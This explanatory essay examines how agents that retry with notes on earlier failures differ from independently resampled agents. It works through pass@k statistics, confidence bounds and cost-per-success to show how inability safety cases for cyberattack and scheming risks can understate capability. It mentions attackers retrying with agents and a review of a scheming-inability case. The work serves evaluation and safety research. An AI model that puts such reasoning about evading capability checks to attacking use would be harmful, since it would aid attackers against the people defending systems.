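# Retries That Learn from Failure and Independent Repeated Attempts by AI Agents

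## Two ways of trying again, and why safety claims depend on the difference

Independent resampling and failure-informed retry are two ways of running an AI agent again on a task that it has failed. In independent resampling, the agent receives the same task and starting files each time, with no record of earlier attempts. In failure-informed retry, it also receives some record of its earlier failures, which can range from the word "failed" to a full account of what it tried and where it went wrong. Capability evaluations, which developers and outside evaluators use to find out what a model can do, mostly use independent resampling. People who return to a task after failing, including those trying to break into computer systems, use what they learned from the failure.

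The distinction matters for safety because a developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that it is unable to do serious harm, and the evidence is usually a set of tests that the model fails. How strongly a failed test supports that argument depends on whether the model's next attempt would learn from the failure or start afresh.

### Attempts, sessions and memory

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, whereas a simple chatbot produces a reply and stops. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and lets the model choose the next step. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

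An attempt is one complete try at a task, from the starting state until the agent succeeds, fails or uses up its budget, which may be a limit on time, money or the number of actions. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test set-up for agents that operate computers, uses the same start and end points. It also requires the agent to start again from the beginning rather than return to a halfway point and try another branch.

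A session is one run of an agent with its own working context, meaning the text that the model can take into account at that moment: its instructions, its earlier steps, the results from its tools. When the session ends, the context is gone. In a blog post that VentureBeat quoted, Anthropic called this the core difficulty of long-running agents, because "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." (The word has a second use. In Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* the session is the stored log of events, which outlasts the run.)

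Persistent memory is text, files or code that an agent saves in one session and can read in a later one. Saving it doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Developer documentation for Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a simple form, a directory of files that Claude can create, read, edit and delete across sessions. The tool comes with a standard instruction for the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that it may lose its context at any moment. For software projects that run over many sessions, the documentation recommends a progress log, which each session reads at the start and updates before it ends.

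### One repair, three attempts

Suppose a dental clinic's booking program shows some appointments on the wrong day. An agent gets the code, a suite of tests and one hour to fix the bug. Each attempt is a single session, and it succeeds if every test passes when the hour is up.

In the first version, the operator wipes everything between sessions. The agent suspects the code that converts time zones, rewrites it, sees no improvement and runs out of time. The operator restores the original program and starts a new session. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the second attempt can differ from the first. The agent spends this session's hour on the calendar display, which also turns out to be fine. In the third attempt it returns to the time zones, with no way of knowing that an earlier session spent an hour there without success. Any of the three attempts might have found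 the real cause. If one fresh attempt in fifty finds it, the third attempt had the same one-in-fifty chance as the first.

If the agent can keep notes, the first attempt goes the same way, but before the hour ends the agent writes down that rewriting the time-zone code changed nothing and that all the wrong appointments come from one imported file. The operator restores the program but keeps the note. In the second session, the agent opens the file and finds that it puts the month before the day, while the program reads the day first. The agent swaps the order everywhere, which fixes those appointments but breaks all the others. It then notes that the order must change for this one file only. In the third session, the agent makes that change in a few minutes and passes.

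Both versions of the agent failed their first two attempts, so their scores were identical. But the agent with notes was close to a repair, while the agent without them had made no progress.

The per-attempt success rate, also written pass@1, is the share of separate fresh attempts that succeed. Cumulative success is the chance of at least one success within a given number of attempts. When the attempts are independent, it is usually called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A retry chain is a series of failure-informed retries at one task, ending at the first success or when the budget runs out. Describing a chain requires the conditional success rate, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. In the example, this rate stayed at one in fifty for the wiped agent and rose for the agent with notes.

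Learning from failure can also lower the chance of success. If the agent had wrongly noted in the first session that the imported file was in order, it might never have opened the file in later sessions, and starting fresh would have worked better. Bai and colleagues compared three published methods of learning from failure with what they call memory-free retry, and found that each method raised the success rate in some settings and lowered it in others. They gave both kinds of retry the same first attempt and the same number of further attempts, to "separate learning across attempts from the benefit of another chance."

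Anthropic's guide advises evaluators to start every trial from a clean environment, since leftover files or a shared shortage of computer memory can make several trials fail for the same irrelevant reason. Leftover files can also raise scores. In some of the company's internal evaluations, Claude gained what the guide calls an unfair advantage by reading the git history, the record of changes to the code, from previous trials. An evaluator measuring a per-attempt rate is right to remove this contamination. But a failure-informed retry consists of looking up what earlier attempts did, so clean environments exclude that ability from the score by design.

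### The inability argument

The nuclear, aviation and railway industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI developers could write them and sorts the available arguments into four kinds. The simplest is the inability argument, which claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The paper's example is a diamond that is safe from a robber because the robber is an infant.

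Nobody can responsibly test whether a model is able to cause a catastrophe, so the safety argument relies on substitute tests. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an adversary, lists strategies that users or the AI system itself could use to cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks that are safe to run, chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategies. *Safety Cases* gives an example based on the concern that AI systems might acquire destructive power on their own. A possible strategy is to survive, copy themselves and earn money on the internet, and a proxy task for that is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. The developers train the system on the proxy tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, to bring out whatever ability it has. If it still fails, that is evidence of safety.

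That step supports the argument only if further premises hold. One is that the systems will remain unable to do these tasks "even as they learn or are modified" during the deployment window, the period the safety case is meant to cover. Clymer and colleagues compare the danger to how humans learn from experience. They imagine a system that cannot develop a biological weapon at first, but infers the missing steps after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

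In that example, training changes the model itself. Notes do not, but the premise has to cover them too, because it concerns what the AI system can do, and a model with a month of notes on a task may be able to do things it could not do without them. Clymer and colleagues suggest monitoring capabilities after release, or forecasting them from the amount of computation used in training, and in either case showing that the system has a comfortable safety margin. A forecast from training computation would miss anything an agent gains through its notes, because writing and using them involves no training. Monitoring could detect these gains if the monitors test the agent with its notes in place.

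Memory of this kind is commercially available. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces a feature that lets deployed agents "learn from every session," and reports that agents at Rakuten made 97% fewer first-pass errors with it. The figure comes from a customer testimonial, with no account of how Rakuten measured it, and it seems to concern mistakes across recurring work rather than repeated tries at one hard task. Though it is poor evidence of how much agents gain from a retry chain, it is good evidence that a deployed agent may have a memory it lacked during testing.

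*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the inability argument for cybersecurity. It defines inability as being incapable of something "even absent any safeguards," and describes it as what developers largely relied on at the time. The template begins with a risk model made up of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In the main example, the AI system might enable a person with technical skills but no security training to find or exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a practice system. The test results must then show that the AI system does not raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level.

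The claim about infrastructure therefore ultimately depends on a score from test tasks, and it can be no better than that score. Goemans and colleagues recognize that a score may understate a model's ability. For the most capable attackers, they want evaluators to keep refining prompts, tools and training until further effort brings little improvement. In that procedure, the evaluators learn from one round to the next, but they must decide separately whether the agent may learn from its own failures at the task. Two evaluators who follow the advice equally well could decide differently.

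A published safety case can leave that choice unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its harness, long-term memory and tools. They raised the same doubt about the evaluations, since a deployed version might have accumulated context.

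### Two errors in reading a per-attempt rate

A low per-attempt success rate can mislead in two ways, and the remedy for one does nothing for the other.

The per-attempt success rate leaves out the number of tries. An agent that repairs the booking program in one fresh attempt out of fifty has a rate of 2%, which looks much like inability. But somebody who runs it a hundred times will probably get a working repair, even if the agent does not improve. Because fresh attempts do not affect one another, an evaluator who knows the per-attempt rate on a task can calculate the chance of at least one success in any number of tries. The cyber template has a related gap, because Goemans and colleagues concentrate on how far AI raises an attacker's skill and leave larger and more frequent attacks to further research.

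The rate also leaves out learning between tries, and fresh attempts can't be used to calculate its effect. A thousand of them would give a precise estimate of the first session's chances but wouldn't show how a third session would do if it started with two sets of notes. An evaluator who corrected for the number of tries would put the chance of a repair within three attempts at about 6%. For the agent with notes, the true figure might be several times higher, or lower if its first note was wrong. The only way to find out is to run the sessions in sequence, with the notes carried forward.

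The natural comparison for this second error is a persistent human attacker. Safety cases already include comparisons between AI systems and people. Clymer and colleagues require a red team that can compete with malicious human actors, which means working out who those actors are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. Goemans and colleagues want to base their thresholds on how real people perform, and where volunteers stand in for attackers in an experiment, they ask whether the volunteers are as determined as real attackers. Determination in a person is largely a matter of trying again with the last failure in mind. Someone who fails to get into a system on Monday knows on Tuesday which approach to drop. An evaluator who compares that person's record with the attempts of an agent whose memory is wiped each time has removed the agent's knowledge of its earlier failures,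 while the person keeps theirs.

The attacker will often be a person using an agent. That person can read the transcript of the failed session and write the lesson into the instructions for the next one, so the agent needs no memory feature.

How much persistence helps an attacker depends on the target. If a live system locks the account or alerts its defenders after a failed try, neither a human nor an agent can keep trying for long, whereas an attacker with a private copy of a program can restore it and start over indefinitely. With a private copy, agents also have an advantage that no human has, because their operator can start a thousand fresh sessions at once, pick out the most useful notes, and give them to the next thousand.

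## How success adds up when attempts are independent

When an operator restores the target and starts every session fresh, the chance of eventual success follows from the per-attempt success rate. Call that rate p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If no attempt affects another, two in a row fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so cumulative success is

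pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the booking-program agent without notes, p is 0.02, and the chance of at least one repair is 18% in ten attempts, 64% in fifty and 87% in a hundred. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then more slowly, because many of the added attempts come after a success and make no difference.

The formula holds only if p stays the same from one attempt to the next, which would not be true for an agent with notes on its failures. The value of p also depends on the whole test set-up, not just the model. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that success rates in its cyber evaluations rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) used per attempt, so each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points. A success rate from short attempts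 is therefore a poor guide to what the same number of long attempts would achieve.

### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

An evaluator never observes p, only successes and failures. The obvious way to measure pass@3 is to make three attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success, but then a single lucky attempt can swing the result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, made more attempts than they needed and averaged over every way of choosing k of them. If c of n attempts succeed, their estimate for the task is

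1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those groups that contain nothing but failures. Averaging the estimates over all tasks gives the pass@k of the test suite.

Suppose an agent succeeds in two of ten attempts, and the evaluator wants to estimate pass@3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures. The other 64 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 64/120, or 53%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives 49%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased downward. It amounts to drawing three attempts from the ten with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice, in place of a different attempt that might have succeeded.

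Chen and colleagues tested Codex on 164 short programming problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The paper prints three of the problems, which Codex solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of attempts. The hardest would probably still be unsolved after a few attempts, but a hundred attempts have a 39% chance of solving it.

The best settings for one attempt may be poor for many. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. For one of the smaller Codex models, a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1, while 0.8 gave the best pass@100. At the higher temperature, each attempt is less reliable, but the attempts vary more, so a large batch is more likely to include a correct one. An evaluator who tunes an agent for its first attempt may therefore underestimate how well it could do with a hundred.

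Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognize a success. A version of Codex with further training produced a working program within a hundred samples for 77.5% of the problems. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the sample with the highest average probability under the model, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. This assumption hardly matters for most break-ins, since an intruder can usually tell whether the attempt worked.

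### What a run of failures leaves open

If every recorded attempt fails, the estimator returns 0% for every k, but ten failures don't prove that p is zero. They only rule out high values of p, because an agent with a high success rate would rarely fail ten times in a row. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with n failures is the one at which n straight failures would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

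| Attempts, all failed | Highest p at 95% confidence | Chance of a success in 100 new attempts at that p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

The last two trial counts come from *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems. It adds that the bound holds only for independent trials drawn from the conditions of actual use. Beyond about thirty attempts, 3/n approximates the bound well, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Medical researchers have long used this rule, since a small trial may record no cases of a rare side effect. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero.

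The right-hand column is a problem for an inability argument. A developer's hundred failed attempts cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate that would give an attacker a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. The same is true for any number of attempts, if the developer and the attacker make equally many. This bound is a worst case, and the real rate may well be zero. But the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, and so needs far more attempts than the attacker is likely to make.

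Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean results are still useful, provided evaluators say which rates they bear on. Kaur considers someone who is undecided between two possible rates of harmful replies and then sees none in 520 test prompts. This result cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14 if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, but by a factor of only 1.3 if they are 0.1% and 0.05%. The same arithmetic applies to attempts at a task, so a test large enough to settle whether an agent succeeds one time in a hundred gives almost no evidence about whether it succeeds one time in a thousand.

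Improving attempts can provide more evidence than adding more of them. In Kaur's invented example, a testing procedure succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against a safe one. A single failure of that procedure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts when the rate in question is 0.1%. Few evaluators know how often their procedure would succeed against a dangerous model, so these rates are hard to estimate, but the example gives a reason to spend a budget on stronger tools and prompts before repetition.

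### Why an average rate can mislead

The bounds above apply to repeated attempts at one task. Evaluators more often publish an average over a suite, and putting that average into the formula can overstate cumulative success. Suppose an agent has p = 0.2 on half the tasks in a suite and cannot solve the other half, so its average success rate is 10%. For ten attempts per task, the formula gives a cumulative success rate of 65%. The agent would actually solve 89% of the possible tasks and none of the impossible ones, or 45% of the suite. The gap widens with more attempts, because the formula's result approaches 100% while the true figure cannot exceed 50%.

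Any variation in difficulty has this effect. Each extra attempt at a task adds less than the one before, so a high p on some tasks doesn't make up for a low p on others. For a particular task, though, the estimate from the average p can also be too low. An attacker who needs to complete a particular task with p = 0.2 has an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with the 65% that the average implies.

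Real evaluations show the same gap between average and cumulative results. *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the OpenAI model succeeded in 28% of its attempts at long attack scenarios and solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. If all 11 had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them on average. Irregular does not give the number of attempts, but uneven difficulty is the most likely reason four scenarios went unsolved.

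The two measures can rank models differently. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a higher average than GPT-5.6 Sol in two of three domains of shorter challenges and about the same average in the third. But Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, while Irregular had earlier reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22. A difference of two challenges is too small to show that Astra is worse at anything, and the number solved at least once also depends on how many attempts the evaluator ran.

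Difficulty usually varies by degrees instead of splitting into possible and impossible. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average success rate would be 50%, and applying the formula to that average would give a 0.1% chance of failing all ten attempts. Averaging each task's chance of failure instead gives 1/(k + 1), or about 9%. Each attempt reduces the chance of failure on a single task by a constant factor, but the failure rate over the suite shrinks much more slowly because the easy tasks are soon solved and the remaining failures come from increasingly hard ones.

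*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this effect to explain why average performance often follows a power law, meaning that it varies with k raised to a fixed power. The paper found enough very hard tasks to produce this pattern in small Pythia models attempting 128 mathematics problems and in frontier systems given 159 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful output. One version of Llama 3 had no such cluster of very hard prompts, and its results did not follow a power law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(α − 1), average failure falls in proportion to k^(−α) once k is large. Success over many attempts therefore depends on how many tasks have a success rate just above zero, and an evaluator who makes few attempts at those tasks will record only failures.

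### What a fixed number of attempts per task can establish

In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) proved that results from n attempts per task determine pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, the results usually leave a range of possible values, no matter how many tasks the evaluator adds.

An evaluator who attempts each task once cannot distinguish a suite in which half the tasks have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0 from one in which every task has p = 0.1. Both give 10% successes on average, however many tasks the evaluator tests, but ten attempts per task would solve 45% of the first suite and 65% of the second. A second attempt at each task can separate them, because both attempts fail on 82% of tasks in the first suite and 81% in the second. Other pairs of suites remain indistinguishable even with two attempts per task.

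The proof extends this to any n. If tasks are drawn at random from a large pool, the record reduces to the shares of tasks with no successes, one success and so on up to n. Those shares determine only the averages of p, p^2 and so on up to p^n over the pool. The failure rate after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which contains powers of p up to p^k when multiplied out. If k is larger than n, some of the necessary averages are missing. Testing more tasks makes the available averages more precise, but getting the missing ones requires more attempts per task. Singh and Singh note that a few special patterns of results determine the whole curve, and that their theorem assumes independent attempts.

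To see how wide the ranges are in practice, they used a public record of 10,000 attempts by two Llama 3 models at each of several hundred mathematics and programming tasks. They worked out what an evaluator could have concluded about 1,000 attempts from only 16 attempts per task, given an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

| Tasks and model | Failure at 1,000 attempts, full record | Range left open by 16 attempts | The same range as success |
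|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 83.2% to 99.9% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 92.4% to 99.997% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 22.5% to 49.7% |

Singh and Singh express the ambiguity as the ratio between the highest and lowest failure rates, which ranges from about 1.5 for CodeContests to over 2,600 for the larger model on MATH. That ratio suits someone who needs a system to work almost every time. Success rates are more useful for judging whether a model can do something, and they are more ambiguous for CodeContests than for MATH. The model might solve under a quarter of the CodeContests programming tasks or nearly half, while the larger model's possible success rates on MATH are all above 92%.

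Going from 16 attempts to 64 narrowed all four ranges, leaving each upper end within 4% of the lower end. This narrowing depended on how difficulty varied in these suites. When Singh and Singh ran the same calculation for difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, the gap at 64 attempts was still 22%.

An actual evaluation has a limited number of tasks as well, and for that case Singh and Singh give a simple bound:

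a^(k/n) ≤ failure after k attempts ≤ b

An evaluator can use n attempts at each task to bound the failure rate after a larger number of attempts, k. The evaluator counts the tasks with no success in n attempts, and standard methods turn that count into a 95% confidence interval, from a to b, for the average failure rate after n attempts across the whole pool of tasks. Further attempts can only lower this rate, so b is also a ceiling on the failure rate after k attempts. If every task were equally hard, the failure rate after k attempts would be the rate after n attempts raised to the power k/n. Any variation in difficulty makes it higher, so the floor is a^(k/n).

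If an agent makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and never solves 95 of them, then a = 0.887 and b = 0.984. For k = 100 the exponent is 10, and 0.887^10 is about 0.30, so the average failure rate after a hundred attempts lies between 30% and 98%, and the success rate between 2% and 70%. An argument that the agent is unable to do the tasks needs a low upper bound on success, and therefore a high lower bound on failure, but that lower bound falls toward zero as k grows. In Singh and Singh's simulations with 16 attempts and k = 1,000, the lower bound on failure was practically zero for all four suites. They call the bound deliberately coarse, since it uses only the number of unsolved tasks and ignores how often the agent solved the others.

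### Forecasting with an assumed distribution

Forecasters get narrower estimates by assuming how difficulty is distributed. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the values of p across a suite follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. They fit these numbers to the counts of successes and failures, then average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted curve. They always make the next attempt on a task with the fewest successes so far, because results on easy tasks are little help in predicting results at large k.

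This method replaces a cruder one, in which researchers plotted measured pass@k on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line. Kazdan and colleagues object that the points on such a plot are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts, and that a power law may hold only for values of k beyond the data. In their tests on mathematics, programming and harmful-request tasks, extending the line sometimes gave predicted success rates above 100%. The beta forecasts came closest to the results of 10,000 recorded attempts per task.

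Their forecasts still depend on the beta curve describing the suite well, and they acknowledge that if it doesn't, even unlimited sampling may not lead to the right answer. Singh and Singh fitted their own beta curve to each of the four Llama suites. On GSM8K, the curve predicted a 0.001% failure rate after 1,000 attempts, while the rate estimated from the full record was about 0.2%. Nearly all of that failure came from one task with a success rate of 13 in 10,000, an outlier that a smooth curve fitted to otherwise easy tasks doesn't capture. On the other three suites, the curve underestimated the model's success. For CodeContests, it predicted 28% when the full record indicated 32%. Underestimating success is the more worrying error in a safety case, though four percentage points is small compared with the range that 16 attempts leave open without any assumptions.

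*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) deals with a different kind of repetition, in which a deployed model receives millions of different queries, each with its own probability of drawing out a harmful response. The chance of at least one harmful response is 1 minus the product of the individual chances of avoiding one, which is the familiar formula with a separate p for each query. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test will probably not include them.

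Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability for each test query and keep the ten highest. Statistical theory suggests that these extreme values, after a logarithmic transformation, should fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

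Ten data points are few, and Jones and colleagues warn that the forecasts vary with the test set. They also assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adjust their queries to the model's replies. Kazdan and colleagues make a similar assumption, and their method excludes self-reflection, code repair guided by error messages, and attack prompts that adapt to the response.

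### From success rates to money

Cost limits an attacker who can retry freely. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or fifty for an agent with a 2% success rate. Multiplying 1/p by the price of an attempt gives the average cost of a success. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines this quantity for language models in general, and it becomes infinite when p is zero. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the same measure for cyber evaluations under the name expected cost per success. An evaluator estimates it by dividing the cost of all runs by the number that succeeded.

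One of Irregular's examples is a challenge about the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. A leading model solved it in only 1.7% of runs, but a run cost $3.81 on average, so a success cost about $224. For a longer challenge, the success rate was 4.16% and the average run cost $40.18, so a success cost about $965. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the cost is this manageable.

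Somebody who sets aside $224, the average cost of one success on the cryptography challenge, can pay for about 59 runs and has a 64% chance of success. A 95% chance takes about 175 runs, or $670. The estimate of the average cost can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. Irregular does not report how many runs the 1.7% success rate is based on. If it was one success in sixty runs, a 95% confidence interval for the average cost would run from about $43 to $9,000.

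The limit on each run also affects the cost per success. Successful runs at the longer challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs often continue to the limit. An operator who stopped each run earlier might pay much less per success. But AISI found that longer attempts succeed more often, so a short limit can end runs that would have succeeded. Doubling the budget of every attempt lowers the cost per success only if it more than doubles p. If doubling the budget adds five percentage points to p, the cost per success falls for an agent that starts at 2% but rises for one that starts at 30%.

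When a model has never succeeded at a task, Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before stopping, since a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 differs greatly from one abandoned after $2. If p is below 3/n, the bound given by the rule of three, the expected cost per success is more than a third of the total spent. An evaluator who spends $10,000 without a success can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that a success would cost more than about $3,300 on average with the same set-up. This is more informative than a success rate of 0%, and readers can compare it with what an attacker might be able to pay.

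Irregular lists several reasons to be cautious about cost estimates. Costs differ between actors, because a well-equipped group may have better tools than the evaluator, while a novice may be unable to reproduce the test set-up. Prices also fall. A success that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, so Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting token counts beside the dollar figures. Live systems often have monitoring and active defenses that test environments lack, and these would raise the real cost. Where detection has serious consequences or a failed attempt closes off the route, the chance of success within the first few attempts can matter more than the cost of a hundred attempts.

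## How success adds up when each attempt learns from the last

Once an agent can use a record of its failures, its chance of success may change from one attempt to the next, and a single p no longer describes it. The conditional success rate takes its place. Let h_t be the chance that attempt t succeeds, given that every earlier attempt in the chain failed. A chain of k attempts fails only if all k attempts fail, so

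cumulative success = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_k)

or 1 − ∏(1 − h_t) for short. If every h_t equals p, this is the formula for pass@k. For the booking-program agent with notes, suppose the rates are 2% in the first session, 10% in the second and 40% in the third. The chance of a repair within three sessions is then 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60, or 47%, compared with 6% for three fresh attempts.

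The first attempt has no failures to learn from, so h_1 is the per-attempt success rate. The later rates depend on the feedback and on what the agent does with it. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) define Seq@K as the share of tasks a model solves within K attempts when it gets feedback after each failure. They add that a score is well defined only if the evaluator specifies the kind of feedback.

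The success rates of later attempts also depend on the target. Once a live system has locked the account, h_t for that route is zero, no matter how good the notes are.

Three simplified cases show how much notes on earlier failures can matter when every attempt starts from the same state. In each case, agents with and without notes are equally likely to succeed on their first attempt.

### Crossing off dead ends

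The simplest use of a failure record is to avoid repeating a mistake. Suppose a task has 50 possible routes, only one of which works, and the agent can test one route per attempt. An agent without notes picks at random each time, so p is 1/50, the same as for the booking-program agent. Cumulative success is again 18% after ten attempts and 64% after fifty.

An agent with notes picks only from the routes it hasn't tried. Before attempt t, 51 − t remain, so h_t = 1/(51 − t). The chance of ten failures in a row is 49/50 × 48/49 × … × 40/41, which cancels to 40/50. The chance of succeeding within k attempts is therefore k/50, or 20% for ten attempts and 100% for fifty.

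Notes help little at first because an agent without them rarely repeats a route when it has tried only a few. On the tenth attempt, the agent with notes has a 2.4% chance of success instead of 2%, and by the fortieth its chance is 9%. Even a perfect list of failed routes only about halves the average number of attempts needed to find the working one, from 50 to 25.5.

Crossing off a route after one failure also assumes that the failure proves the route doesn't work. Suppose the agent makes a mistake one time in five when it tries the right route. Both versions then have a 1.6% chance of succeeding on the first attempt. After fifty attempts, the agent with notes has an 80% chance of having succeeded. If it hasn't, it has crossed off every route, including the right one. The agent without notes has only a 55% chance of having succeeded by then, but it catches up after about a hundred attempts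 unless the agent with notes starts its list again.

### Keeping partial progress

Notes can help far more when a task has several stages and the agent can save the ones it has solved. Suppose there are five stages, the agent has a 0.3 chance of passing each, and a session ends at the first failed stage. A single session then has a 0.3^5, or 0.24%, chance of success, and twenty independent sessions have a 4.7% chance of at least one success.

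Thirty percent of those sessions pass the first stage and 9% pass the first two, but the operator discards this progress each time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loss when language models sample complete solutions to problems with several parts. One run may solve the first part and another the second, while no run solves both.

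Now suppose the agent saves each solved stage and can repeat it without error in later sessions. Each session resumes at the first unsolved stage and ends when the agent fails a stage, so each unsuccessful session contains exactly one failure. The agent completes the task within twenty sessions if it solves the fifth stage before its twentieth failure.

We can calculate this chance by supposing that the agent always makes 24 tries at stages, even if it finishes early. It completes the task in time exactly when at least five of these tries are passes, because then at most 19 are failures, and it runs out of sessions only at the 20th failure. The probability of exactly i passes is C(24, i) × 0.3^i × 0.7^(24 − i).

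| Passes in 24 tries | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.20% |
| 2 | 0.97% |
| 3 | 3.05% |
| 4 | 6.87% |
| Four or fewer | 11.1% |

The chain therefore succeeds 89% of the time. About 900 independent sessions would have the same chance of producing at least one success. The conditional success rate rises from 0.24% in the first session to 11% in the tenth and 18% in the twentieth. It approaches 30%, the chance of passing the last stage once all the others are done.

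The advantage of saving progress grows quickly with the number of stages. With five stages, success takes an average of 412 independent sessions, compared with about 13 when progress is saved. With ten stages, it takes about 169,000 independent sessions, compared with about 24 when progress is saved. Liu and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the expected number of tries grows only in proportion to the number of steps, provided the agent's checks on its saved results are accurate enough and don't reject too many correct results.

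These results depend heavily on how the difficulty is spread across the stages. If four of the stages were trivial and the agent passed the fifth only 0.24% of the time, a single session would succeed as often as before. But notes that let the agent skip the trivial stages would not help it, and twenty sessions would have a 4.7% chance of success with or without them. An evaluator could distinguish these two tasks by also recording the stage at which each session ended, but not by recording only whether it succeeded.

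The agent must also check accurately whether it has solved a stage. In the procedure that Liu and colleagues analyze, an agent keeps the first result that passes a check and tries again only after a rejection. Extra tries make the agent less likely to end a stage without an accepted result, but they do not make accepted results more reliable. If each of five saved stages has a 5% chance of being wrong and the agent never revisits them, all five will be right at most about 77% of the time, no matter how many sessions the agent runs.

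Even a correct result may not carry over to the next attempt. The target may use values that change at every reset, and Bai and colleagues require an agent to read these again each time. Repeating the solved stages may also use up the time needed for the next stage.

The calculation also keeps the chance of passing each stage at 0.3, although the agent might learn something about a stage from failing it, and the saved text might affect its work on other stages. Liu and colleagues gave four DeepSeek models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems. The models solved the second problem 36% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first, and 57% of the time when it included an answer to the first. The two prompts also had different instructions, so the included answer may not explain the difference.

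### Learning the wrong lesson

A record of failure can mislead the agent. In one online-shopping task that Bai and colleagues describe, an agent that kept an account of its first failure also failed its next five attempts. An agent retrying from the same starting point without memory tried a different product and succeeded immediately.

Suppose an agent succeeds on its first attempt 10% of the time. If it fails, it writes a note. Half the time, the note fixes the agent on a dead route, and it never succeeds. Otherwise, the note is useful and raises its success rate to 30% for every later attempt. Cumulative success after k attempts is

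0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^(k − 1))

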